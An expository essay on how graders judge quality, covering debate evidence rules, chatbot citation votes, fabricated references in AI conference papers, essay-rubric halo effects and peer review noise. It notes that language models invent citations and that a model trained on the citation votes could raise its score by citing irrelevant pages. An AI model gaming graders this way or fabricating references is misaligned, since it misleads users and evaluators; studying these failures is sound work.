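Debaters can argue about whether a genuine quotation supports a claim. Suppose Ana says that banning petrol cars would greatly reduce asthma, and accurately quotes a real report: "Hospital admissions for asthma fell by 12% in the two years after the city restricted petrol cars." The report's next paragraph adds that admissions fell by 11% in similar cities without restrictions, which suggests that the restrictions account for only about one percentage point of the fall.

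A formal allegation of an evidence violation would fail, because the report exists and Ana changed none of its words. Ben would have to notice the next paragraph and explain to the judge why it matters. If he doesn't, Ana may win on a claim that her own source undermines.

Judges have good reasons to let debaters argue over what a piece of evidence proves. This is often the main disagreement in a debate, and a judge who ruled on it separately would be doing the debaters' work. The NSDA even lets debaters use a philosopher's arguments to reach a conclusion the philosopher rejects, as long as they make clear that the analysis is their own.

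Judges still have to interpret some texts, because they can't tell just by comparing the wording whether a changed word "significantly" alters a conclusion, or whether an author was stating a view or only describing it. These rules are much better at protecting authors from misquotation than judges from bad inferences.

### Whether people who rate AI answers check the sources

A person who asks a chatbot a question usually has no opponent to read the sources and point out a passage that undermines the answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined which answers people prefer in that situation. On a public website, users put questions to two anonymous AI models that could search the web, then voted for the better answer. In seven weeks in spring 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

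The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model that included differences between the two answers, such as length and number of citations. The coefficient was 0.209 for citations and 0.334 for length. If two answers are otherwise equal, an increase of one unit in the normalised citation difference raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The same increase in the length difference raises it to about 58%.

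To test whether answers with more citations were simply better supported, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had an AI system split each answer into claims. The system then fetched the page cited for each claim and labelled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations had similar positive associations with votes (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), while the number of contradicting citations had no significant association.

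Users apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as good ones, but the votes don't show whether people opened the links. Some of the pages counted as irrelevant were on a related subject or nearly supported the claim, so a user who skimmed one might still have been satisfied. The analysis is also correlational. Users may have liked an answer with many irrelevant citations for other reasons, and only an experiment that added citations to the same answer or removed them could isolate the effect of the citations.

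Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally won more votes than comparable models without that step, even though they cited fewer sources. With the number of citations held constant, users tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to reject answers that cited Wikipedia, though the effects were small, with coefficients all below 0.1 in size. When the researchers read some of the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for recent news.

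These votes would be a poor signal for training a model to cite sources well. A reward model trained on them would reward an irrelevant citation (0.27) nearly as much as a supporting one (0.29). Irrelevant pages are much easier to find, so the model being trained could raise its score by citing more of them.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent academic references with plausible authors, titles and journals, and some researchers have published papers containing them. Peer reviewers know far more about their subject than most chatbot users, but they also overlook bad references.

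*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, describes a scan of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero makes AI-detection software. Its program flagged references it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and staff then checked them by hand. They published a list of 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, although at least three reviewers had read each paper. The company had earlier found 50 such references in papers under review for another AI conference, ICLR 2026.

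Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their main fault. Ansari classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details, such as a genuine title with the wrong authors. In four, the main fault was a real identifier that led to a different paper, and 29 others had this as a secondary fault. A reviewer who clicks on one of these links finds a real paper and may look no further. Ansari classified all the references alone, so nobody has measured how reliable the categories are.

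The reviewers who missed these references probably never read the reference lists closely. One accepted paper cited work by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another cited "John Smith and Jane Doe". A reader could find those names suspicious without opening a link. Ansari argues that reviewers missed the references because they mixed true and false details in this way, but the study did not observe any reviewers.

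The number of papers with fabricated references rose steeply at conferences on language technology. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences of 2024 and 2025. The researchers used software to extract the references and look for their titles in databases of published work, then searched by hand for those it couldn't match. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no such work, or if at least two key details differed from the closest match.

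They found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025 alone had 154, or 3.7% of its papers. These figures are minimums, because they searched mainly for references to the same group of conferences and to the preprint site arXiv, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

The hand check was essential. The software had flagged 2,950 papers, but Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in only a tenth of them, so a conference that rejected every flagged paper would mostly punish innocent authors. Many of the false alarms came from errors in reading the files or matching titles. They confirmed a fabrication in about 5% of papers with a single flagged reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. Even a confirmed fabrication doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper, since authors may have copied the reference from a database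 or another article.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on teaching computing, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Across all the publications it covers, manual checks confirmed 30 fabrications among 464 suspicious references.

Larger audits suggest such references are still a small share of the total. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) covers 111 million references from four collections of papers and estimates at least 146,932 non-existent citations for 2025. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares that audit with a study in the *Lancet*, the estimated rate ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology site bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which is used mainly by social scientists.

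NeurIPS can reject a paper for a fabricated citation, much as the NSDA disqualifies a debater for one. The main difference is that a debater can win by catching a false quotation, whereas a reviewer gains very little from spending an evening looking up forty references.

### Counting citations, finding them and reading them

A grader can count an answer's citations, check that the sources exist, or check that they support the claims. Here is how two invented answers to the same question do under each method.

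| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8 | 4 |
| Citations to real sources | 7 | 4 |
| Citations that support the claim | 3 | 4 |

A grader who counts citations prefers A, which has eight to B's four. Removing A's fabricated citation still leaves A ahead by seven to four. The grader ranks B higher only after reading the sources.

Checking that sources exist has more effect when a failure disqualifies an answer than when it only lowers the score. Under a rule like the NSDA's, the one fabricated citation would disqualify A. But A's writer could replace it with a real page that has nothing to do with the claim. A would then pass the check, and a grader who then counted citations would prefer it by eight to four. Training an AI model against such a grader would reward the same substitution.

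Checking whether a source supports a claim takes much more work, because someone has to read the source and understand the claim. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI system for this, but only on about 3% of their conversations, because of the cost and the difficulty of downloading pages. Debate tournaments rely on the opponent, who has a strong motive to read the source but may lack the time or knowledge to find any flaw.

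A citation can also support a false claim. An answer that blames New York's cold winters on the Earth's distance from the Sun might cite a real web page that makes the same mistake. A grader who read the page would find that it fully supports the answer, and would need some knowledge of astronomy or a second source to discover that both are wrong.

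## Essay marking: scoring content apart from language

A teacher marking essays has no opposing speaker to point out a false claim or a misleading quotation. The teacher has to judge the facts, the reasoning and the language, often in one quick reading. Many schools and exam boards try to keep these judgements apart by using an analytic rubric, which gives each one a separate mark.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

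Analytic rubrics draw heavily on a study of how much graders disagree without them. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, recruited 53 readers for the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They sorted 300 papers by first-year college students into nine grades, with no criteria from the researchers.

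Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31, where 0 means the grades were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group readers with similar patterns of grades, and found five "schools of thought". They classified the readers' comments on the papers to work out what each school cared about. Vanguri lists what went into each school in *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) about Style*.

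| School of thought | Typical subjects of its readers' comments |
|---|---|
| Ideas | Relevance, clarity, development and persuasiveness |
| Form | Organisation, coherence and analysis, but also spelling |
| Flavor | Style, originality, interest and sincerity, but also the quality of ideas |
| Mechanics | Punctuation, grammar and sentence structure |
| Wording | Choice of words, clichés and jargon, but also logic |

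These groups do not separate content from language very cleanly, because form includes spelling and wording includes logic. They also mostly do not match the readers' professions, although the three readers who fitted "flavor" best were all writers or editors.

In 1966 Diederich turned the findings into a scale with eight criteria. Teachers gave up to five points for each criterion, then weighted and added the points. Haswell (2014) says in *Paul B. Diederich?* that Diederich wanted to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their disagreements. Suppose one teacher gives an essay four points for ideas and two for mechanics, and a colleague does the reverse. Before weighting, both would award six points, and they could see their disagreement only in the separate marks.

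Researchers used the scale for more than two decades, and Haswell traces later rubrics for second-language writing directly back to it. Critics, including Haswell in earlier work, have accused the 1961 study of reducing good writing to a few categories.

Rubric categories can also mean different things to different teachers. Vanguri collected 120 rubrics from American writing teachers in 2009. Only 23 contained the word "style", and they used it in seven main senses, from eloquence to the format of references.

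Graders agree more easily on some criteria than on others. Diederich and colleagues thought that objective tests could measure mechanics and wording well enough, but saw no way to measure ideas, form or flavor reliably. An organiser who picks the criteria that graders agree on most will therefore tend to favour language over content. Jeong (2015) notes that research on rubrics has concentrated on whether graders agree.

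### A clean essay and a complete one

*Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) tested whether a rubric stops language from influencing the marks for content. The researchers prepared two answers to a question about the history and effects of economic globalisation and the role of information technology in outsourcing. One was fluent and correctly spelled but described globalisation only in broad terms and cited no sources. The other answered every part of the question and cited sources, but the researchers had inserted 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure.

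More than 300 students took part. Some studied education, and most of these were already working as new teachers. The others mainly studied business and marketing. Each student marked one of the two essays, first with a single mark out of 100 and then with a rubric. The rubric gave 25 points each for organisation, for understanding the argument and for understanding the goals and implications of globalisation, 15 for sources and only 10 for mechanics, so the complete essay should have scored much higher.

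| Graders | Essay | Average mark without rubric | Average mark with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Clean but incomplete | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| Education students | Complete but with errors | 72.8 | 58.5 |
| Business students | Clean but incomplete | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| Business students | Complete but with errors | 73.1 | 59.2 |

Graders gave both essays lower marks when they used the rubric, but they lowered the complete essay's marks more. Among education students, the clean essay's lead grew from about 7 points to 9.5. Among business students, the complete essay's lead shrank from 5 points to less than a point. Graders also disagreed more with the rubric, as the standard deviation of the marks rose in every group, from between 10 and 13 points to about 15.

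Graders erred most clearly in marking sources. The clean essay had no citations, yet they gave it an average of 8.7 out of 15 for sources, almost as much as the complete essay's 9.3. The clean essay also scored higher for understanding the goals and implications of globalisation, 18.2 to 16.1. Several graders defended their low marks for the complete essay by saying that a student who hadn't bothered to check the spelling deserved a poor grade.

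The experiment has serious weaknesses. The two essays differ in much more than their errors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of spelling. The clean essay discussed some economic and political effects of globalisation, and a fair grader might have given it credit for that. The researchers did not assign the graders to groups at random, and every grader marked without the rubric before using it.

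The published figures are also inconsistent. The marks for the separate criteria come from 287 graders of the clean essay, but the two groups that received it had only 156 members. In those groups, the clean essay averaged about 63 with the rubric, compared with the 68 that Rezaei and Lovorn report for all 287, so its overall lead was about four points instead of nine. At least one grader awarded 22 points out of 15 for sources, so some of the credit for missing citations may reflect carelessness as well as a halo effect.

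### More spelling errors in the same essay

Adding errors to an otherwise identical essay is a better test. Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, did this with four argumentative essays by secondary-school learners of English, two strong and two weak. Each essay had one version with one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and another with seven. Each of 51 trainee teachers marked all four essays, two with few errors and two with many.

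The trainees correctly gave the error-filled versions lower marks for spelling. They also marked these versions lower on five of the six scales that spelling should not have affected, including how well the writer supported the arguments. The exception was the scale for whether the essay had a clear introduction and conclusion. Jansen and colleagues suggest that this was easier to judge separately from spelling because graders only had to look at the beginning and the end.

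A general instruction to ignore language may not be enough. In experiments from the 1960s that Jansen and colleagues describe, graders were told to mark a history essay only on its content, but they still gave lower marks to versions with more than three errors per 100 words.

A specific warning was more effective. Jansen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 66 new trainees and told 30 of them that, according to research, spelling errors strongly influence teachers' assessments. The other 36 were only asked to be balanced and fair. The warning reduced the effect of spelling on the marks for supporting arguments, vocabulary and completing the task. It made no significant difference to the marks for grammar, paragraph organisation, or the introduction and conclusion. A one-sentence warning is easy to add, but the organiser has to know in advance which feature is misleading the graders.

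Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, looked for such features in unaltered texts. They had 200 trainee primary teachers use nine criteria to mark stories by sixth-grade learners of English, which two trained experts had already marked. They then used the experts' marks on all nine criteria to predict the trainees' mark on each one. If the trainees had judged each criterion separately, only the experts' mark on that criterion would have helped predict theirs.

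The quality of a story's vocabulary influenced the trainees' marks for seven of the other eight criteria, and so did its spelling. These effects were modest (standardised coefficients between 0.13 and 0.32) but larger and more widespread than those of any other feature.

A grammar mark can look accurate but depend on other qualities of the writing. The trainees' grammar marks correlated with the experts' at 0.50, but the experts' grammar marks had no significant effect once the researchers took the other criteria into account. Spelling, vocabulary, punctuation and the links between sentences predicted the trainees' grammar marks instead. Marking this way works for a pupil who is good at everything, but it penalises one who builds correct sentences and spells badly. Experienced teachers might do better, since 77% of the trainees had never assessed an English text before.

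### One trait for each grader

A grader who marks only one trait can't let that mark influence the marks for other traits. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, tried this at the education company Pearson, using 2,000 responses to a seventh-grade writing task. Four groups of 40 graders each marked a single trait: the development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling and grammar. A fifth group marked all four traits.

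Marks for different traits were more alike when the same graders gave them. Marks for development and organisation correlated at 0.56 when separate groups of specialists gave them, and at 0.73 when one group marked every trait. That group's marks for organisation correlated more strongly with its own marks for development (0.73) than with the specialists' marks for organisation (0.65). The correlation between two graders was also slightly higher among the specialists (0.47 to 0.55) than in the group that marked every trait (0.39 to 0.49).

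Traits were still correlated when specialists graded them, as they should be, because pupils who organise their work well often have good ideas too. But Lai and colleagues also found signs that something besides the assigned trait was affecting the specialists' marks. This is plausible, because a grader who marks only ideas still sees the spelling. Whoever runs the marking could correct the spelling before that grader reads the essay, so that neither the errors nor an earlier mark for them could influence the mark for ideas.

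Lai and colleagues did not assign graders to the groups at random, so some of the differences may come from the graders rather than the method. Marking each trait separately also takes four readings of an essay instead of one. Lai and colleagues note that testing programmes usually have one person mark everything because it is cheaper.

Changing the order of the criteria takes much less effort. In a South Korean experiment, eleven newly trained graders marked 30 essays three times for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They saw one criterion at a time and could not go back to change a mark. The graders distinguished the criteria slightly better in a random order than in the usual order or its reverse. Both fixed orders put content next to organisation and vocabulary next to language use, so the mark for one criterion may influence the mark for a similar one that follows.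 The difference was small, and eleven graders are too few to establish that random order helps.

### What training changes

Rezaei and Lovorn thought training might have helped their graders. In a follow-up, *Assessing the Assessment* (Lovorn and Rezaei, 2011), they gave 55 current and future teachers a two-hour workshop on designing and using rubrics and on the biases that can affect graders. Near the end, 28 participants marked the clean essay and 27 marked the complete one, using the earlier rubric. The figures below for untrained graders come from the first study.

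| Criterion (maximum) | Clean essay, untrained | Clean essay, trained | Complete essay, untrained | Complete essay, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation (25) | 16.6 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 19.8 |
| Understanding the argument (25) | 17.9 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.5 |
| Goals and implications (25) | 18.2 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| Sources (15) | 8.7 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| Mechanics (10) | 7.0 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
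| Total (100) | 68.2 | 67.3 | 58.8 | 83.1 |

The complete essay now led by 16 points, and the trained graders agreed with one another more closely. They gave the clean essay much less credit for sources, but still 3.8 points, although it had none. Its total hardly changed, because higher marks for organisation and mechanics almost made up for lower marks elsewhere.

Trained graders also gave the complete essay 7.2 for mechanics instead of 4.5, although it still contained all 20 errors. They may have been more lenient about mistakes. Strong content may also have raised the mark for spelling, reversing the halo effect.

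The workshop probably helped, but this study can't show by how much. It compares small groups of volunteers with graders from an earlier study, and the volunteers marked the essays just after the researchers had discussed bias with them. Rezaei and Lovorn cited research suggesting that the effects of training may fade. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* also mentions two studies, from 1994 and 2015, in which training did not make graders agree more.

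Large testing programmes usually add sample answers that illustrate each level of the scale. Lai and colleagues' graders studied pupils' essays with explanations of the correct marks, then had to match the experts' marks on further samples before they could start work. Even so, two graders gave an essay exactly the same mark only 52–61% of the time on a four-level scale. Graders trained this way also learn the judgement of whoever marked the samples, so if those experts were too impressed by polish, the graders would be too.

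### Averaging several readers

An organiser can also improve reliability by averaging the marks of several graders. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that if the marks of two single graders correlate at r, the average marks of two panels of k graders each will correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The readers in 1961 had a median correlation of about 0.3. For panels of five such readers, the formula gives a correlation of 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. Raising it to 0.9 would take panels of 21.

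The formula treats each mark as the sum of a part that all graders share and an error specific to one grader. With a correlation of 0.3, the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance in a single grader's marks and the error for 70%. Averaging five graders' marks leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the error variance by five, from 70% of the original variance to 14%. The shared part then accounts for 30/44, or 68%, of the variance in the average mark.

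But the shared part includes everything graders respond to in the same way, whether or not it should count. Suppose 20 of the 30 shared units come from the quality of the ideas and 10 from a shared liking for polished writing, and the two are unrelated.

| Graders in each panel | Correlation between two panels | Variance due to ideas | Variance due to polish | Variance due to personal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
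| 1 | 0.30 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Extra graders still help, because ideas explain more than twice as much of the variation in scores with five graders as with one. But the share explained by polish grows at the same rate, so it is always half the share explained by ideas. Even an unlimited panel would sometimes place a polished essay above a plain one with better ideas, and a second panel of the same kind would agree. Comparative judgement has the same limit if most graders choose the more polished essay.

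Statistical corrections for harsh or erratic graders do not solve this problem. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* estimates the average gap between the marks given in a large assessment and the "true" marks. The gap was about 70% of the standard deviation of the marks for style and 50% for content. Content marks therefore look more dependable, but a model that infers the true marks from the graders' marks can't detect a mistake that all the graders make.

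### Length and automated marking

Essay graders also seem to favour longer essays, much as chatbot raters favour longer answers. Jansen and colleagues kept all their essays between 450 and 465 words because earlier research had found that length affects marks. In 2005 Les Perelman, then a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, examined marked sample essays published by the organisers of the SAT, an American college admissions test. He reported that a person could have predicted the marks from length alone more than 90% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates how much length itself influenced the graders, because students with more to say may also write more in a short exam, and organisers tend to publish clear examples of each level.

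Automated marking can reproduce these habits because developers have to calibrate the software on human marks, as Lai and colleagues point out. If high-scoring essays tend to be long and use rare words, a program can predict the marks quite well from those features without analysing the argument. The prediction fails when an essay is long and uses rare words but argues badly.

Perelman and a group of students demonstrated this in 2014 with the BABEL Generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. A commercial marking program gave a BABEL essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6. A person who read a few sentences would have noticed that it made no sense. Current language models write long, correctly spelled essays that do make sense, so a grader may have to check the claims to discover that the argument is wrong.

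## Peer review: soundness, presentation and the errors reviewers miss

Peer reviewers are researchers who judge other researchers' papers for a journal or conference. They usually know the subject well enough to check the claims, so a well-written but mistaken argument should impress them less than it would a trainee teacher or a chatbot user.

### Four scores and an overall rating

At NeurIPS (2026), each reviewer scores a paper from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality means technical soundness, including whether the evidence supports the claims. Clarity means good writing and organisation, with enough detail for an expert to reproduce the results. NeurIPS adjusts these definitions to the kind of paper, so reviewers shouldn't mark down a purely theoretical paper for lacking experiments. ICLR has used the labels soundness, presentation and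 contribution for similar scores.

The reviewer then gives an overall rating from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). There is no formula for calculating this rating from the four scores, as two invented papers illustrate.

| Paper | Quality | Clarity | Significance | Originality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A reviewer who averages the scores will rate the papers equally. One who thinks doubtful results are worthless, however clearly explained, might give A a 5 and B a 2. The scale favours the second reviewer, because its descriptions of the overall ratings cover technical flaws, evaluation and impact but not the writing. Still, a reviewer who found A exhausting to read could prefer B without breaking any rule. On the World Schools mark sheet, by contrast, style counts for 40% of the mark, whoever is judging.

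In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) measured how differently reviewers combine criterion scores into an overall rating. Using 33,371 reviews from NeurIPS 2022, they calculated the overall rating that best fitted each combination of criterion scores, requiring that a higher criterion score never lower the overall rating. Reviewers' actual ratings differed from the fitted ones by an average of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. Some of this difference may come from merits and faults that the form doesn't list.

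A formula would remove the disagreement about weights, but a simple average would let B's clear writing make up for its doubtful results. A minimum score for quality would prevent that, much as a misquotation loses a debate under American evidence rules no matter how well the debater speaks.

Either rule would depend on the quality score being right. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and a 3 means the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. NeurIPS tells area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, to judge the reviewers' comments instead of relying on their scores or confidence.

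### How many planted errors reviewers find

Researchers have tested whether reviewers notice unsound work by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers reported. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues planted errors in a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses.

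These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), has described putting eight errors into a paper and finding that no reviewer spotted more than five. One of those reviewers wrote to *Times Higher Education* that their report had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the journal wanted. An editor would have needed no more than that to decide whether to publish.

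*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger test with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received the same three reports of medical trials, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning the treated patients may have differed from the others from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. A reviewer who stopped after finding a fatal flaw would probably have recommended rejection, so the letter writer's explanation doesn't account for the reviewers who didn't.

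A journal can combine several reviewers' lists of errors. The average reviewer of the first paper found 29% of the major errors. If three reviewers each had a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of one another, together they would find 64% of the errors on average, or 5.7 of the nine. The real total is probably lower, because reviewers tend to catch the same obvious errors and miss the same obscure ones.

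Training did not help much. In the same experiment, one group of reviewers attended a workshop, a second studied a self-taught package and a third had no training. According to ASAPbio, which promotes new approaches to scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group at first, but the advantage had gone six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so an editor could mistake their harshness for skill.

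*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines this experiment with three others, 616 reviewers in total, and finds no effect of training on the quality of reports. The trials varied a lot and the estimate is imprecise, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper with or without training, which leaves little time to check every method and calculation.

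### Better prose and longer reviews

In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross tested whether good writing makes reviewers think more highly of the research, something the planted-error studies don't show. They had papers by PhD students in economics edited for language, then asked 30 economists to each judge five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version.

*Writing Matters* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the main results. The economists found the edited papers 0.53 standard deviations easier to read and rated them 0.2 standard deviations better overall, or 0.4 points on an 11-point scale. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference. The effects were larger for papers that were badly written before editing.

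This could be a halo effect, as with spelling errors in essay marking. But the economists may also have understood the edited papers better and noticed good ideas that the originals had obscured. World Universities judges would allow credit for that, because they count style as a way of conveying reasons. Feld and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Repeating the experiment with planted errors could distinguish them, since better understanding should help reviewers find the errors, while a halo effect would make reviewers more forgiving.

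The effect of extra length is easier to interpret if the added words contain nothing new. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews of NeurIPS papers by repeating headings, restating the summary and copying in the paper's abstract. The average review grew from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs, none of whom had handled these papers, to rate either an original or a padded review out of 7.

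| Rating | Scale | Increase with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | 0.56 |
| Covers everything required | −2 to 2 | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | −2 to 2 | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations | −2 to 2 | 0.31 |
| Demonstrates understanding of the paper | −2 to 2 | 0.25 |

The padded reviews averaged 4.29 overall and the originals 3.73. Evaluators also rated the padded reviews higher on all four separate criteria, so separating the criteria did not prevent the bias. The largest increase was for coverage, perhaps because a long review looks thorough to someone who doesn't compare it with the paper. Evaluators might take more care if their ratings had consequences, which these did not.

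Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors are poor judges of the reviews they receive. They compared reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and that other people had rated about equally. On a 7-point scale, authors rated reviews recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than those recommending rejection.

### AI-written papers and reviews

Language models can polish a paper or lengthen a review in seconds, so good presentation may now reveal less about the work behind it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence from research proposals. Six language models wrote proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and experts compared some of them blind with human papers published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The experts distinguished between the two qualities, but a reviewer who relied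 on presentation would have seen a much smaller gap.

AI-written reviews became a practical problem for ICLR (2026), which received 76,139 reviews. The organisers ran two AI detectors on all of them and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. Area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI to improve the wording of sound judgements. It was stricter about fabricated references in papers, and rejected papers confirmed to contain them.

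At ICML, another large AI conference, the *LLM Policy* instead lets reviewers choose between a policy that forbids AI and one that permits limited help. Even the permissive policy doesn't let them ask an AI system for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. *AI's latest casualty* (2026) reports that ICML rejected about 500 papers because reviewers connected with them had broken the stricter policy. Such rules leave the judgement to a person, who may still miss most of the errors.

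NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which every reviewer may use a supplied language model on some papers but must review others without one. Comparing the two sets of reviews would show how AI changes a reviewer's comments and scores. To find out whether it makes reviewers more accurate, the organisers would also need papers with known errors. Asking people to rate the reviews would not be a safe substitute, because Goldberg and colleagues found that padding a review can raise its rating.

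### Two committees for the same paper

Two experiments at NeurIPS measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. The organisers gave a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers and area chair. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
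|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Most papers were rejected by both committees, so the 23% disagreement rate understates how much they differed over which papers to accept. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, and only 99 were on both lists. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different with another set of reviewers.

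Many of the disputed papers were borderline. Area chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could go either way, and if those don't count as disagreements, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. Agreement was lowest on the top papers. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

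The committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575. If each committee had three reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of about 0.31 between two individual reviewers. Diederich and colleagues found the same median correlation in 1961 among readers who graded student essays without criteria. NeurIPS reviewers do not seem to have agreed more closely than those readers, despite their expertise and a detailed form, although papers submitted to a conference probably vary less in quality than first-year essays.

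*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same kind of noise at ICLR from ordinary review scores, without duplicate committees. In the setting closest to NeurIPS 2021, its simulation gives almost exactly the disagreement Beygelzimer and colleagues observed.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the organisers of the 2014 experiment, attributes the disagreement to subjectivity in reviewers' assessments. One reviewer may care most about originality and another about rigour, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Agreement would not prove the committees right, since both could have missed the same errors.

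### A famous author's name

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) found that an author's name alone can change reviewers' verdict on a paper. Two of the researchers, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the little-known Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. A finance journal sent it to reviewers with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's or neither. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

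A reviewer could reasonably place some trust in a laureate, since successful researchers may make fewer of the mistakes that are hard to see from a paper. But all the reviewers had the same text, and a gap of 42 percentage points is very large. The experiment used a single paper, so the gap might be smaller for a paper whose merits were easier to judge.

Hiding authors' names prevents reviewers from responding to them, but it does not seem to help reviewers find errors. Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' identities from some of their reviewers, who noticed no more weaknesses than the others and had about half the odds of recommending rejection. For example, if half of the reviewers who knew the names had recommended rejection, only a third of those who didn't would have.

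Results from other trials conflict on whether anonymity improves reviews. Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found no difference large enough to matter to an editor. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), each of 127 papers went to one reviewer who could see the authors' names and one who could not. The second group's reviews scored higher, at 3.5 out of 5 against 3.1, although hiding the names concealed the authors' identities from only 73% of that group. Ratings of reviews are also weaker evidence than counts of the planted errors reviewers catch, since the rater may respond to length or tone.

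NeurIPS and ICLR both hide authors' names from reviewers, although authors may post their papers online under their own names. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR received reports of threats and attempted collusion. It restored the scores from before the discussion began and assigned new area chairs.

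### Checklists and plans without results

Reporting checklists list the details a paper should contain, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a trial that tested adding a review based on reporting guidelines. The extra review may have improved the papers slightly, but the result was inconclusive. A checklist can help a reviewer notice that the authors never explained their randomisation, but the reviewer still has to recognise when a fully explained method is biased.

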